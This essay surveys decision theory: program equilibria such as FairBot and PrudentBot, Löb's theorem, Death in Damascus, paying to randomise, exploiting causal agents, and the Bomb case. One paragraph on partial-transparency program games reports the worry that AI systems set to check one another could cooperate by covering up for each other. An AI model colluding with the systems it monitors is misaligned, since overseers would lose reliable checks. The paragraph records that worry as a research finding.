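5. Both FairBots find a proof, and both cooperate.

The argument also holds when the two programs have different source code. They can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common.

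The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Oesterheld points out that the theorem applies in the same way whichever act is the good one. Two programs that defect if they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, would defect against each other by the same five steps.

As described, FairBot isn't a real program, because no program can search through infinitely many proofs and then report that it found nothing. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that search only for proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. Filan notes that this approach has an advantage over simulation, because the proof doesn't get longer as the programs become harder to exploit, whereas Oesterheld's simulator slows down as ε shrinks. But a simulator can deal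 with opponents about which it may be hard to prove anything, such as neural networks.

Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot and his randomised simulator also cooperate with each other. The simulator cooperates if FairBot does, and this is provable in arithmetic from the simulator's code. For FairBot, playing against the simulator is therefore like playing against a copy, and Löb's theorem applies as before. CliqueBot cooperates with neither of them.

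### PrudentBot

FairBot can prove that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too and gives up $1,000. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, which would cooperate even with DefectBot.

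For the second test, PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger formal system, Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that FairBot won't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would contain such a proof, because it proves everything, and no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Without the extra assumption, PrudentBot couldn't prove that FairBot, or another PrudentBot, defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against both.

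With the twins' payoffs, the program in each row does the following and earns these amounts:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Defects, $1,001,000 | Defects, $1,000 | Defects, $1,000 | Defects, $1,000 |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates, $1,000,000 | Defects, $1,000 | Cooperates, $1,000,000 | Cooperates, $1,000,000 |
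| **PrudentBot** | Defects, $1,001,000 | Defects, $1,000 | Cooperates, $1,000,000 | Cooperates, $1,000,000 |

PrudentBot does what a functional agent would do in all four matches. A functional agent asks whether her opponent would still cooperate if her own function returned "defect", whereas PrudentBot checks how its opponent plays against another program, DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that programs of this type need some such check to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. If a program cooperates with FairBot and considers only what it can prove about how its opponent plays against the program itself, it can't tell FairBot from CooperateBot, because it can prove that both will cooperate.

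PrudentBot's second test can lead it to cooperate when it should defect. For example, a program might recognise DefectBot's exact text and defect against it, but cooperate with every other program, whatever that program does. It passes both of PrudentBot's tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and loses $1,000. A functional agent would see that the program's cooperation doesn't depend on her output, and would defect. Oesterheld agrees that the second test is something of a hack, though he knows of no fully satisfactory replacement.

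No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal among programs of its type, but found obstacles to each definition they tried.

### Spurious proofs

Filan suggests a more direct way to exploit CooperateBot. A program could first try to prove "if I defect, my opponent will cooperate", and defect if it succeeds. But in ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if an agent isn't going to take an option, every statement about what follows from her taking it is true, however absurd. A proof of one of these statements is spurious, meaning it is valid but gives her no information about the option.

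The usual illustration is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose an agent's code contains a list of comparisons, each of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". The agent goes down the list and tries to prove each one from her own source code and a description of the situation. When she proves one, she stops and takes the option with the larger payoff. Suppose the first comparison on the list, P, is "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

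If P is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. She then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. She doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, because its "if" clause is false. P is therefore true if it is provable. This argument relies only on the agent's code and the situation, so it can be formalized in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

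Everything she has proved is true, and she has made no logical error, but her proof about the $10 is valid only because she acts on it. Two FairBots cooperate through the same kind of self-supporting proof, but theirs leads to the outcome they were built to reach.

The order of the search can prevent the mistake. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that starts with the best outcome and looks for an option that provably leads to it. In this example, the agent first tries to prove that taking the $5 gets her $10. If she could prove that, she would take the $5 and get only $5, which would make the proved statement false, so no such proof exists as long as arithmetic is consistent. She then proves that taking the $10 gets her $10, and takes it.

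This repair works when the procedure is choosing for itself, but can fail when it evaluates a different program. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a program has three possible outputs, High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its code always returns Low. Because the program provably never returns Med, one can prove that if it returned Med it would get 3. The procedure may therefore name Med as the program's best option. They doubt that logical implication is the right way to formalise what would happen if an agent chose differently.

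Filan's program would cooperate against a copy of itself because it can't prove that defecting is safe. But Oesterheld notes that another program using the same formal system may be unable to confirm this. It would have to show that no proof of a certain statement exists, which again requires the system to prove its own consistency. So a FairBot may be unable to prove that an agent will cooperate even when the agent is willing to.

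The graph version of FDT avoids spurious proofs because it doesn't derive consequences from a false statement, but someone must first draw the graph's arrows.

### Choosing a program and choosing an act

Suppose an agent who follows CDT must submit a program to play against FairBot. If she submits DefectBot, FairBot defects and she gets $1,000. If she submits FairBot, both programs cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. Her opponent reads the program she submits, so her choice causes its response, and she should submit FairBot. Unlike the programmer who writes the code for both twins, she writes only one of the two programs.

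Suppose instead that the causal agent is a program that is already running, and that FairBot has a copy of her code but can't see what she does. Her act has no effect on her code, so she treats FairBot's response as fixed. Defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever that response is, so she defects. A FairBot that can follow this reasoning finds no proof that she cooperates, so it defects too, and she gets $1,000. The result is the same whether FairBot searches for a proof before or after she acts, as long as it sees only her code.

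A functional agent in the same position treats FairBot's search as depending on her output. She gets $1,000,000 if her function returns "cooperate" and FairBot can prove it, and $1,000 if her function returns "defect". She therefore cooperates, as long as her code is simple enough for FairBot to analyse.

| | Submits a program to play FairBot | Already running, and FairBot has her code |
|---|---|---|
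| **Causal agent** | Submits FairBot, gets $1,000,000 | Defects, gets $1,000 |
| **Functional agent** | Submits FairBot, gets $1,000,000 | Cooperates, gets $1,000,000 |

The theories therefore agree about which programs do well and which one to submit, but they disagree about an agent whose code someone else already has. A functional theorist holds that the agent's choice still determines what that code outputs, and therefore what FairBot can prove about it. A causal theorist answers that submitting a program affects the program that reads it, but producing an output in a sealed room does not.

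The existence of cooperative program equilibria doesn't favour FDT, because the definition of equilibrium compares the results of submitting different programs, and a causal agent can make that comparison too. Filan also observes that CliqueBot follows a fixed rule and doesn't calculate expected utility. Barasz and colleagues drew inspiration from proposed alternatives to CDT, but when they ask whether their theorems show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, they answer "no, not yet". They point out that their programs might need perfectly reliable exchange of source code and very long computations.

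Reading an opponent's code can even be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein discuss Slepnev's game between a human and a program that can simulate her completely. Each writes down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The human knows little about the program except that it predicts well, so she writes 9, expecting it to adapt. The program predicts this, writes 1 and collects $1. A causal player who could submit a program against this opponent would do well to submit one that always writes 9. Soares and Fallenstein are uncomfortable that the better predictor ends up with less money, but they offer no remedy.

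### Programs that see only part of the code

Complete access to an opponent's code is rare in practice. One company's AI system might be able to query another's without seeing its internals, or might know only which family of models it belongs to. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) extend program games to such cases in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's actual code. The rules of the game determine how much this distribution depends on the program the opponent really submitted.

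If the probabilities always single out the right program, the result is Tennenholtz's game. If they don't depend on what the opponent submits, each player is in effect choosing an act. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation in an evolutionary model in which more successful programs spread through a population. They regard this as a possible danger because AI systems assigned to check one another could cooperate by covering up for each other.

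They also made the theory of length-limited proofs more rigorous by writing it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. In the process, they worked out the result of a match that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open, between a length-limited FairBot and a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

The less a program reveals about itself, the less a causal player can influence her opponent through the program she submits. When it reveals nothing, she should submit DefectBot, even if the other player is her exact twin and will submit the same program. A functional player facing her twin would still submit a program that cooperates.

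## A predictor that works against the agent, and the use of a random coin

A program that can read or copy an agent may use what it learns to harm her. The standard example is Death in Damascus, a problem that Gibbard and Harper based on an old story. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. He chose a city yesterday, after predicting where she would be, and he can't change his choice. If they are in the same city tomorrow, she dies.

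In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares value her life at $1,000 and charge her $1 to flee. Death's forecasts are perfect. They suggest one way to explain this, which is that he runs a copy of whatever procedure she uses to decide. Her payoffs are:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays** | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Agent flees** | $999 | −$1 |

A twin or a Newcomb predictor can make an agent rich by matching her choice, but here a match kills her.

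### Advice that reverses

Let p be the probability that Death is in Damascus. Under causal decision theory (CDT), staying is worth (1 − p) × $1,000 and fleeing is worth p × $1,000 − $1. An agent who is 90% sure that she will stay is also 90% sure that Death is in Damascus, so she values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. But if she is 90% sure that she will flee, Death is probably in Aleppo, so she values staying at $900 and fleeing at $99. Whichever act she expects to perform, the other looks better. Unlike in the twin dilemma, the answer here depends on p, which changes with her intentions.

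James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius both deal with this by following Brian Skyrms in treating deliberation as a gradual process. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) describes how it works. The agent starts out unsure what she will do and calculates what each act is worth. She then raises her probability of performing any act that looks better than her current overall expectation, without becoming certain that she will perform it. This changes her beliefs about where Death is, so she calculates again. If her adjustments shrink, she eventually reaches an equilibrium, where both acts are worth the same and she has no reason to adjust further.

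With these payoffs, the acts are worth the same when 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000 × p − 1, so p is 0.5005. The agent ends up with a credence of 0.5005 that she will stay and 0.4995 that she will flee. The first figure is above one half because the $1 journey is worth making only if Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus. She values each act at $499.50, although she knows that Death will find her.

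Causal theorists disagree about what she should then do. Joyce allows her to pick either city, using any tie-break. Levinstein and Soares read Arntzenius as telling her only what to believe, but Armendt reports that Arntzenius treats acting from the equilibrium as a "mixed" act, a probabilistic blend of staying and fleeing. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that the mixed-act proposal often relies on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's view. Schwarz discusses the idea that decision theory should recommend a state of mind, which in unstable cases would be indecision.

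Armendt thinks that CDT needs no rule about equilibrium. By CDT, the right act at each moment is whichever is best by the agent's current beliefs. When her beliefs change, the right act may change too, but that doesn't make the earlier judgment a mistake. Deliberation also takes time, so an agent who sees where hers is heading can simply pick an act. This answers the complaint that CDT contradicts itself, but it doesn't explain why she should ever pay $1 to die in Aleppo, which all these accounts permit.

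Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent compares only the outcomes in which Death is where she is. If her function returns "stay", so does Death's copy, and she gets $0. If it returns "flee", she gets −$1, so she stays at once. Her growing confidence that she will stay doesn't affect the comparison, because each hypothetical already puts Death in the city she chooses. One advantage of FDT, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, is that an agent needs no special procedure to check a choice against the beliefs it produces. An evidential agent also stays. The practical gain is small, since the agent dies under all three theories and a causal agent who follows her equilibrium probabilities loses about 50 cents on average.

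### A coin that Death can't copy

To escape, the agent must make her destination depend on something that Death can't reproduce. A coin in her head may not be enough. Suppose she runs a random-number routine and stays with probability 0.5005. She sees no pattern in the results, but if the routine is part of her code, Death's copy runs it from the same starting state and gets the same number. Levinstein and Soares call such a coin pseudo-random. Like her deliberate choices, it leads her to the city where Death is waiting. (A coin that kept her in Damascus 60% of the time would not even satisfy her by causal standards, because fleeing would then look better, at $599 against $400. A note in their paper has this the wrong way round.)

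In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed published a problem that Levinstein and Soares call Random Coin. Fleeing is now free, and the agent can buy an indeterministic coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy it, but he can only guess how it will land. If she chooses without it, he still predicts her choice perfectly.

For a causal agent, staying is worth (1 − p) × $1,000 and fleeing is worth p × $1,000. These add up to $1,000, so at least one is worth $500 or more. The coin gives her an even chance of avoiding Death wherever he is, so using it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1, or $499, and she declines it. Deliberation doesn't help, because at equilibrium staying and fleeing are worth $500 each and the coin is still worth $499.

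A functional agent values staying at $0, fleeing at $0 and the coin at $499, so she buys the coin. Death's copy of her also returns "buy", so he still foresees her decision, but the coin rather than her function now determines which city she goes to. She would pay anything below $500 for the coin, while a causal agent would pay nothing. About 500 of every 1,000 agents who bought the coin would survive, compared with none of those who refused it.

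Randomising helps only when a match is bad for the agent. If exact twins in the prisoner's dilemma each tossed their own fair coin, they would average $500,500, about half of what they get by cooperating. Randomising also fails if the predictor can respond to it. In a variant by the philosopher Paul Weirich, which Armendt mentions, Death interrupts his appointments to track down anyone who randomises. A functional agent would then not pay the dollar to randomise.

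Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would refuse the coin. Lu defends the refusal in *On Dicing with Death*, arguing in part that an agent who can randomise in her own head has no reason to pay for a coin. A functional agent would agree if her mental randomising were unpredictable, but the problem stipulates that it is predictable.

Lu doubts that Death could be such a good predictor. Causal deliberation ends in a tie, and the agent has no reason to break it one way rather than the other. A simulation of her reasoning could therefore predict the tie but not her choice. This is plausible for a person whose choice depends on noise in her brain. But a deterministic program must have some rule for breaking ties, and an exact copy has the same rule.

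Lu also describes a footballer taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. She has a gadget that randomises the direction of her kick but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches her until she kicks, the gadget makes his forecast unreliable, so a causal agent would use it. In a second version, he picks a side as she steps onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would now scar her without helping her score, and that people who want to buy the coin wrongly imagine that Death is still watching. But if the goalkeeper still saves 99% of ordinary shots with his eyes shut, players who use the gadget score about half the time and the rest score 1% of the time. Lu accepts that causal agents do badly in such cases and blames their situation, as Joyce does in Newcomb's problem.

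### Death on Olympus

In Random Coin, whether either city is a better choice than the coin depends on where Death is. Staying in Damascus is better than using the coin if he is in Aleppo and worse if he is in Damascus. Levinstein and Soares therefore add a problem in which FDT recommends an act that CDT can't recommend on any view of deliberation.

The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Cheating Death is worth $1,000 to her, so surviving on Olympus leaves her with −$1. If she dies there, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, so dying on Olympus leaves her with $500.

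| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent in Aleppo** | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Agent in Damascus** | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Agent on Olympus** | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

In every column, climbing pays less than going to either city, so both cities dominate it in the causal sense. Even if a causal agent were certain that she would climb, she would conclude that Death was on Olympus and that she could get $1,000 in a city instead of $500. She therefore goes to a city, finds Death there and gets $0. A functional agent considers only the three cells in which Death is where she is. These pay $0 in either city and $500 on Olympus, so she climbs. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) climbs too, so these cases count against CDT but don't favour FDT over EDT.

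Levinstein and Soares regard Olympus as the more general counterexample, because every standard version of CDT forbids the climb. But a causal theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has already accepted this kind of result. She can say that the climber had $1,000 waiting in either city and settled for $500. Random Coin is harder for her to answer, because comparing the coin with each city isn't enough to justify refusing to buy it. As Lu points out, she can appeal to dominance there only if she counts mixed acts as options. She then values a free mental coin at $500 wherever Death is, $1 more than the coin on sale, but this calculation ignores Death's ability to predict the mental coin.

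### Selling boxes to a causal agent

Death comes for the agent whatever decision theory she follows. By contrast, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causal agent could decline to play and lose nothing, but pays to play.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. They both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys contains $3 with probability 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 on average, and he loses an average of $0.25.

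A causal buyer treats the contents as fixed. The seller left at most one box empty, so his probabilities that each box is full must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1, or $0.50, to him. Declining is worth $0, so he buys, however much he suspects the seller. Once he has paid, he agrees with her that the box is worth only $0.75.

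The argument assumes that the buyer cares only about expected money, knows the rules and can't randomise in a way that defeats the seller. A seller whose predictions are right 60% of the time can still profit by putting $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least $0.125 but loses $0.10 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the case to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who has a deterministic program's source code can predict it perfectly.

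Functional and evidential buyers expect to lose $0.25 if they buy a box and nothing if they don't, so they decline. The functional buyer's choice depends on how the seller makes her predictions. If she based them on a trait such as eye colour, and he didn't know his own, he would treat the boxes' contents as fixed and buy a box for the same reason as a causal buyer.

### Seeing the trap coming

A causal theorist can reply that her agent may refuse a deal that comes in stages, because he can foresee how it will end. For example, the seller might try to profit from the buyer's regret by letting him return the box later for a small fee. Ahmed notes that a causal buyer who expected to return the box might never buy it.

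Oesterheld and Conitzer show how the seller can exploit this foresight. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. He can't commit to declining on Tuesday, and on Monday he predicts his Tuesday choice as he would any other future event. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He could have refused on both days and lost nothing. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

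Many causal theorists accept that an agent's plans can change over time, as they do in Newcomb's problem once the predictor has made its forecast and the agent can no longer influence what is in the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction before either decision, and the buyer's view changes only because Tuesday's choice is now the one he is making.

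Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* has a similar structure. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000, and a brain scan has already determined which box the agent will eventually take. She can take a box now, or accept $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. CDT tells her to turn down the $1,000, although she can foresee that refusing it will leave her $1,000 poorer and no better off in any other way.

The reply that deliberation ends in indecision doesn't help with the two boxes either. A causal buyer may be undecided about which box to buy, but he values each at $0.50, so he still prefers buying to declining. His indecision protects him only if it makes his pick unpredictable. If he uses a real coin, the seller can watch for a toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin would then cause him to lose, so a causal buyer chooses without it, and she can predict him again. Her method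 works less well if she only predicts a toss and leaves both boxes empty in advance, because a buyer who thinks she expects a toss may believe that both are empty and decline.

### Revised forms of CDT

Other replies change the theory. Some causal theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best by causal standards once the agent knows she will make it. None of the three options in the seller's game is ratifiable without a coin. If the buyer knows he will take one box, the other looks better, and if he knows he will decline, both are probably full, so buying one looks better. Ratifiability also doesn't justify paying for Ahmed's coin. An agent who knows she will buy it thinks Death is equally likely to be in each city, so she would rather pick a city herself and save the dollar.

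Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more promising change. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including, for each box, one in which that box is probably empty, and judge each option by its lowest expected value across them. Each box then looks like a bad deal, so he declines. The same rule would lead an agent to buy Ahmed's coin. Staying is worth about $0 if Death is almost certainly in Damascus, and fleeing is worth about $0 if he is almost certainly in Aleppo, but the coin is worth $499 in both cases. If the agent also has a mental coin, she must consider the possibility that Death has predicted it. This version still respects causal dominance, so it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and forbids climbing Olympus.

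Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk, in which a cautious agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If a buyer counts a one-half chance of winning as only one quarter, a box that is equally likely to be full or empty is worth −$0.25 to him, and he declines. But as he becomes surer that he will decline, he thinks it more likely that both boxes are full, so his preference can reverse. Solomon considers how this caution interacts with gradual deliberation. The caution doesn't justify buying Ahmed's coin, because at equilibrium each city already offers an even chance of survival and costs $1 less than using the coin.

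Oesterheld and Conitzer also discuss policy-CDT, under which an agent follows the plan she would have committed to before her first decision. She avoids the $0.20 payment, because a plan to refuse both offers beats a plan to pay. Policy-CDT makes no difference when the boxes are her only decision. It also has odd results, since even a trivial earlier choice can change what the agent should do. Under policy-CDT, if she decided whether to eat a peppermint before a Newcomb predictor scanned her, she should take one box. Likewise, she should climb Olympus if she made the same choice about a peppermint before Death made his forecast.

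| | Random Coin | The seller's boxes | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT with deliberation** | Declines the coin | Buys a box | Goes to a city |
| **CDT judging by the worst case** | Buys the coin | Declines | Goes to a city |
| **Risk-averse CDT** | Declines the coin | May waver | Goes to a city |
| **Policy-CDT, with no earlier decision** | Declines the coin | Buys a box | Goes to a city |
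| **FDT** | Buys the coin | Declines | Climbs |

A causal theory can recommend the climb if the agent's decision, or the rule behind it, causes Death's forecast. Levinstein and Soares name Spohn's version of CDT as the only possible exception they know of. On his account, deciding to climb causes Death to go to Olympus. The updateless CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe also recommends the climb if the forecast depends causally on the agent's decision rule. A causal theorist who adopts either version must also give up two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

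## When the agent has already seen what the other program did

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see into box B, and in the twin dilemma she can't see into the other room, so she can fairly easily imagine the other program's output changing along with her own. This is harder once she has seen that output, but under functional decision theory (FDT) she may still have to do so.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

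Suppose both boxes are transparent. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing box B full, will take only that box. Her forecasts are right 99% of the time. The agent sees that box B is full.

A causal agent conditions on what she sees. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 and taking one gets her $1,000,000, so she takes both. An evidential agent also takes both, because her choice can't give her new evidence about the contents of a box she can already see into.

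FDT's formula doesn't condition on what the agent has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the functional agent's graph with two separate outputs of her decision function, one for the input "full" and one for "empty". The forecast determines which input she receives, and so which output her body carries out. When she sees a full box, she intervenes on her output for "full". The forecast depends on that output, so it changes in her hypotheticals even though she has already seen the result.

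If her output for "full" is "one box", box B is full with probability 0.99 and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor makes a mistake and the agent sees an empty box. Her output for "empty" has no effect on the forecast, so in that case she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Her expected payoff is $990,000 + $10 = $990,010. If her output for "full" is "two boxes", she gets $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and $1,000 with probability 0.99, which comes to $10,010 + $990 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box and leaves behind $1,000 that she can see. She would do the same if the predictor were right only 50.03% of the time. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00". They also write "OBS = full" into the formula at this point, but their figures leave that condition out.)

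When the agent considers taking both boxes, she mostly imagines seeing an empty box. Schwarz objects that FDT can judge an act by situations in which the agent never performs it. His example is refusing to pay a blackmailer. According to FDT, one reason to refuse is that the agent probably wouldn't have received the threat, but then she would have had nothing to refuse. He concludes that FDT isn't a theory about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and that its defenders should stop describing it that way.

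Among 1,000 players of each kind, the typical results are:

| | See a full box | See an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Functional agents** | 990, who get $1,000,000 each | 10, who get $1,000 each | $990,010 |
| **Causal agents** | 10, who get $1,001,000 each | 990, who get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

The causal agents do at least as well as the functional agents in each column, but far fewer of them are in the first column, so Schwarz says that which theory does better depends on how we measure success. He would compare the agents within each column, but admits he can't prove this is the better test.

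### Which input the predictor used

Under FDT, an agent controls a forecast she has already seen only if the predictor worked out how she would respond to seeing it. Suppose the predictor simulated her in front of an opaque box, and someone later replaced the lid with glass. The simulation's input was an opaque box, so how she responds to seeing a full one had no influence on the forecast. If she sees the million, she takes both boxes and collects $1,001,000.

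This reasoning assumes that her outputs for different inputs can vary separately. Schwarz asks whether we can suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem while holding its answers to other problems fixed. If we can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's graph avoids this by giving each observation its own node, but they don't say why a change in one output should leave the others unchanged.

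The advice becomes harsher if the predictor instead fills box B when she forecasts that the agent would take only box B on seeing it *empty*. An agent with that disposition finds the box full 99% of the time and can then take both boxes without affecting the forecast, so the disposition is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000, or $990,990, on average. Taking both boxes whatever the agent sees is worth $11,000 on average. A functional agent who sees an empty box therefore takes only that box, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

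### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* raises the stakes from $1,000 to the agent's life. In MacAskill's case, called Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it may contain a bomb that would burn the agent slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and kept Left empty if it took Left. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts. In a note, she explains that she forecast Right and so put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and nobody will predict her behaviour again, so she can't gain a useful reputation by taking Left.

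Let D be how bad burning to death is for her, measured in dollars. MacAskill applies FDT as follows. If her function returns "Left", there is a bomb with probability 10⁻²⁴, so her expected loss is D × 10⁻²⁴. If it returns "Right", she almost certainly pays $100. A functional agent would therefore take Left unless she thought burning to death was worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars (a hundred trillion trillion), or that no amount of money could make up for it. If D is $10 billion, for example, the expected loss from Left is a hundred-trillionth of a dollar.

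A causal agent treats the bomb's presence as fixed, whatever she chooses. She loses D if she takes Left and $100 if she takes Right, so she takes Right. An evidential agent also takes Right, because she already knows the bomb is there and neither choice is evidence against it.

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and of what each act will get her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. He considers this one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, because an agent who knows every outcome doesn't need expected utility. He answers the reply that nobody should be completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle would hold for near-certainty.

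The principle also rules out taking only one box when the agent can see the million. But it doesn't apply to the twin dilemma or to Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, because the agent doesn't know what the other program did. Abram Demski points out in a reply to MacAskill that a fully certain agent would also be certain of her own act, which leaves her nothing to decide. He accepts the principle only for agents who were certain from the start. The agent in Bomb wasn't certain from the start, since the predictor might have forecast Left.

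### What the simulation saw

FDT's advice depends on whether the simulation saw the note, which MacAskill doesn't specify. One reader of his post considers both possibilities. If the simulation saw no bomb, it had no reason to pay $100, so it should have taken Left. An agent who then sees a bomb can infer that the predictor has made its one mistake in a trillion trillion. The agent's response to the bomb didn't influence the prediction, so she should take Right, and FDT gives the same advice. FDT recommends Left only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

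Readers of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defence of FDT on LessWrong, found a further difficulty. If the predictor always leaves a note that truthfully states her forecast, an agent could do the opposite, taking Left when the forecast is Right and Right when it is Left. Every forecast about that agent would then be wrong, so a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times can hardly ever leave such an agent a true note. One reader worked out that if notes are very rare but usually true, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note reports a bomb. He argued that MacAskill had worked out FDT's advice for a problem without notes and applied it to a problem with one.

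This is a fair criticism of the case as MacAskill wrote it, but a small change avoids it. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes a version called Bomb*, in which Left is transparent and there is no note. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and puts one there only if the forecast is Right. An agent who would take Left almost never sees a bomb, so she can't regularly prove the predictor wrong. Taking Right covers the agent's living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up, instead of costing $100. A functional agent who sees the bomb takes Left unless burning to death is about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning.

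### Whether the agent could be the simulation

According to the 2025 defence of FDT, the agent who takes Left doesn't know that she will burn, because she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. The post compares her to a person who wakes up in one of two identical rooms, chosen by a coin toss. The box in the room contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so taking it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what the person should do if the coin landed tails would be pointless, because the person can't tell whether it did. The post claims that MacAskill makes the same mistake when he asks what an agent should do given that the bomb is real.

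Even if the agent is unsure whether she is real or simulated, ordinary causal reasoning doesn't lead her to take Left. Suppose she cares only about the real agent and expects to take Right. Both the simulation and the real agent then see a bomb, so she might think she is equally likely to be either. If she is the simulation, taking Left saves the real agent $100. If she is the real agent, taking Left kills her. The real agent's choice therefore has the higher stakes, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where the simulation's choice does. Taking Left makes causal sense only for an agent who is already confident that she would take it. Such an agent would expect the predictor to almost never show the real agent a bomb, so seeing one would be strong evidence that she is the simulation.

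FDT's advice doesn't depend on this doubt, either here or in Newcomb's problem. A reader of the 2025 post pointed out that FDT still seems to recommend Left if the predictor analyses the agent's brain instead of simulating her.

Some defenders go further and reject the question of which instance she is. The 2025 post claims that she is both of them, at different times. *Notes on can you control the past* (2022) similarly holds that if an agent's algorithm runs in several places, no further fact determines which one is really her. Schwarz rejected the related suggestion that a blackmailed agent who refuses to pay is probably only a hypothetical version of herself. He said he was sure that he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

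### Judging the policy or the act

The main defence of Left compares policies across all the situations the agent might have been in, and it doesn't depend on who she is. Out of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left on seeing a bomb, about one sees a bomb and burns to death, and the others save $100. Nearly all agents who would take Right see a bomb and pay $100. Demski compares someone who complains about burning to a gambler who calls a good bet foolish because he lost it, even though the odds were a trillion trillion to one in his favour.

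The comparison leaves out that the agent still has a choice. A gambler who could withdraw his stake after seeing that the dice had gone against him would do so, however good the odds had been, and the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right. Critics such as Bentham's Bulldog argue that the rarity of the situation doesn't matter, because the bomb is in the box and the agent knows that burning will gain her nothing. A defender has to answer that an agent who would withdraw her stake could never have been offered such good odds, because the predictor would have foreseen the withdrawal.

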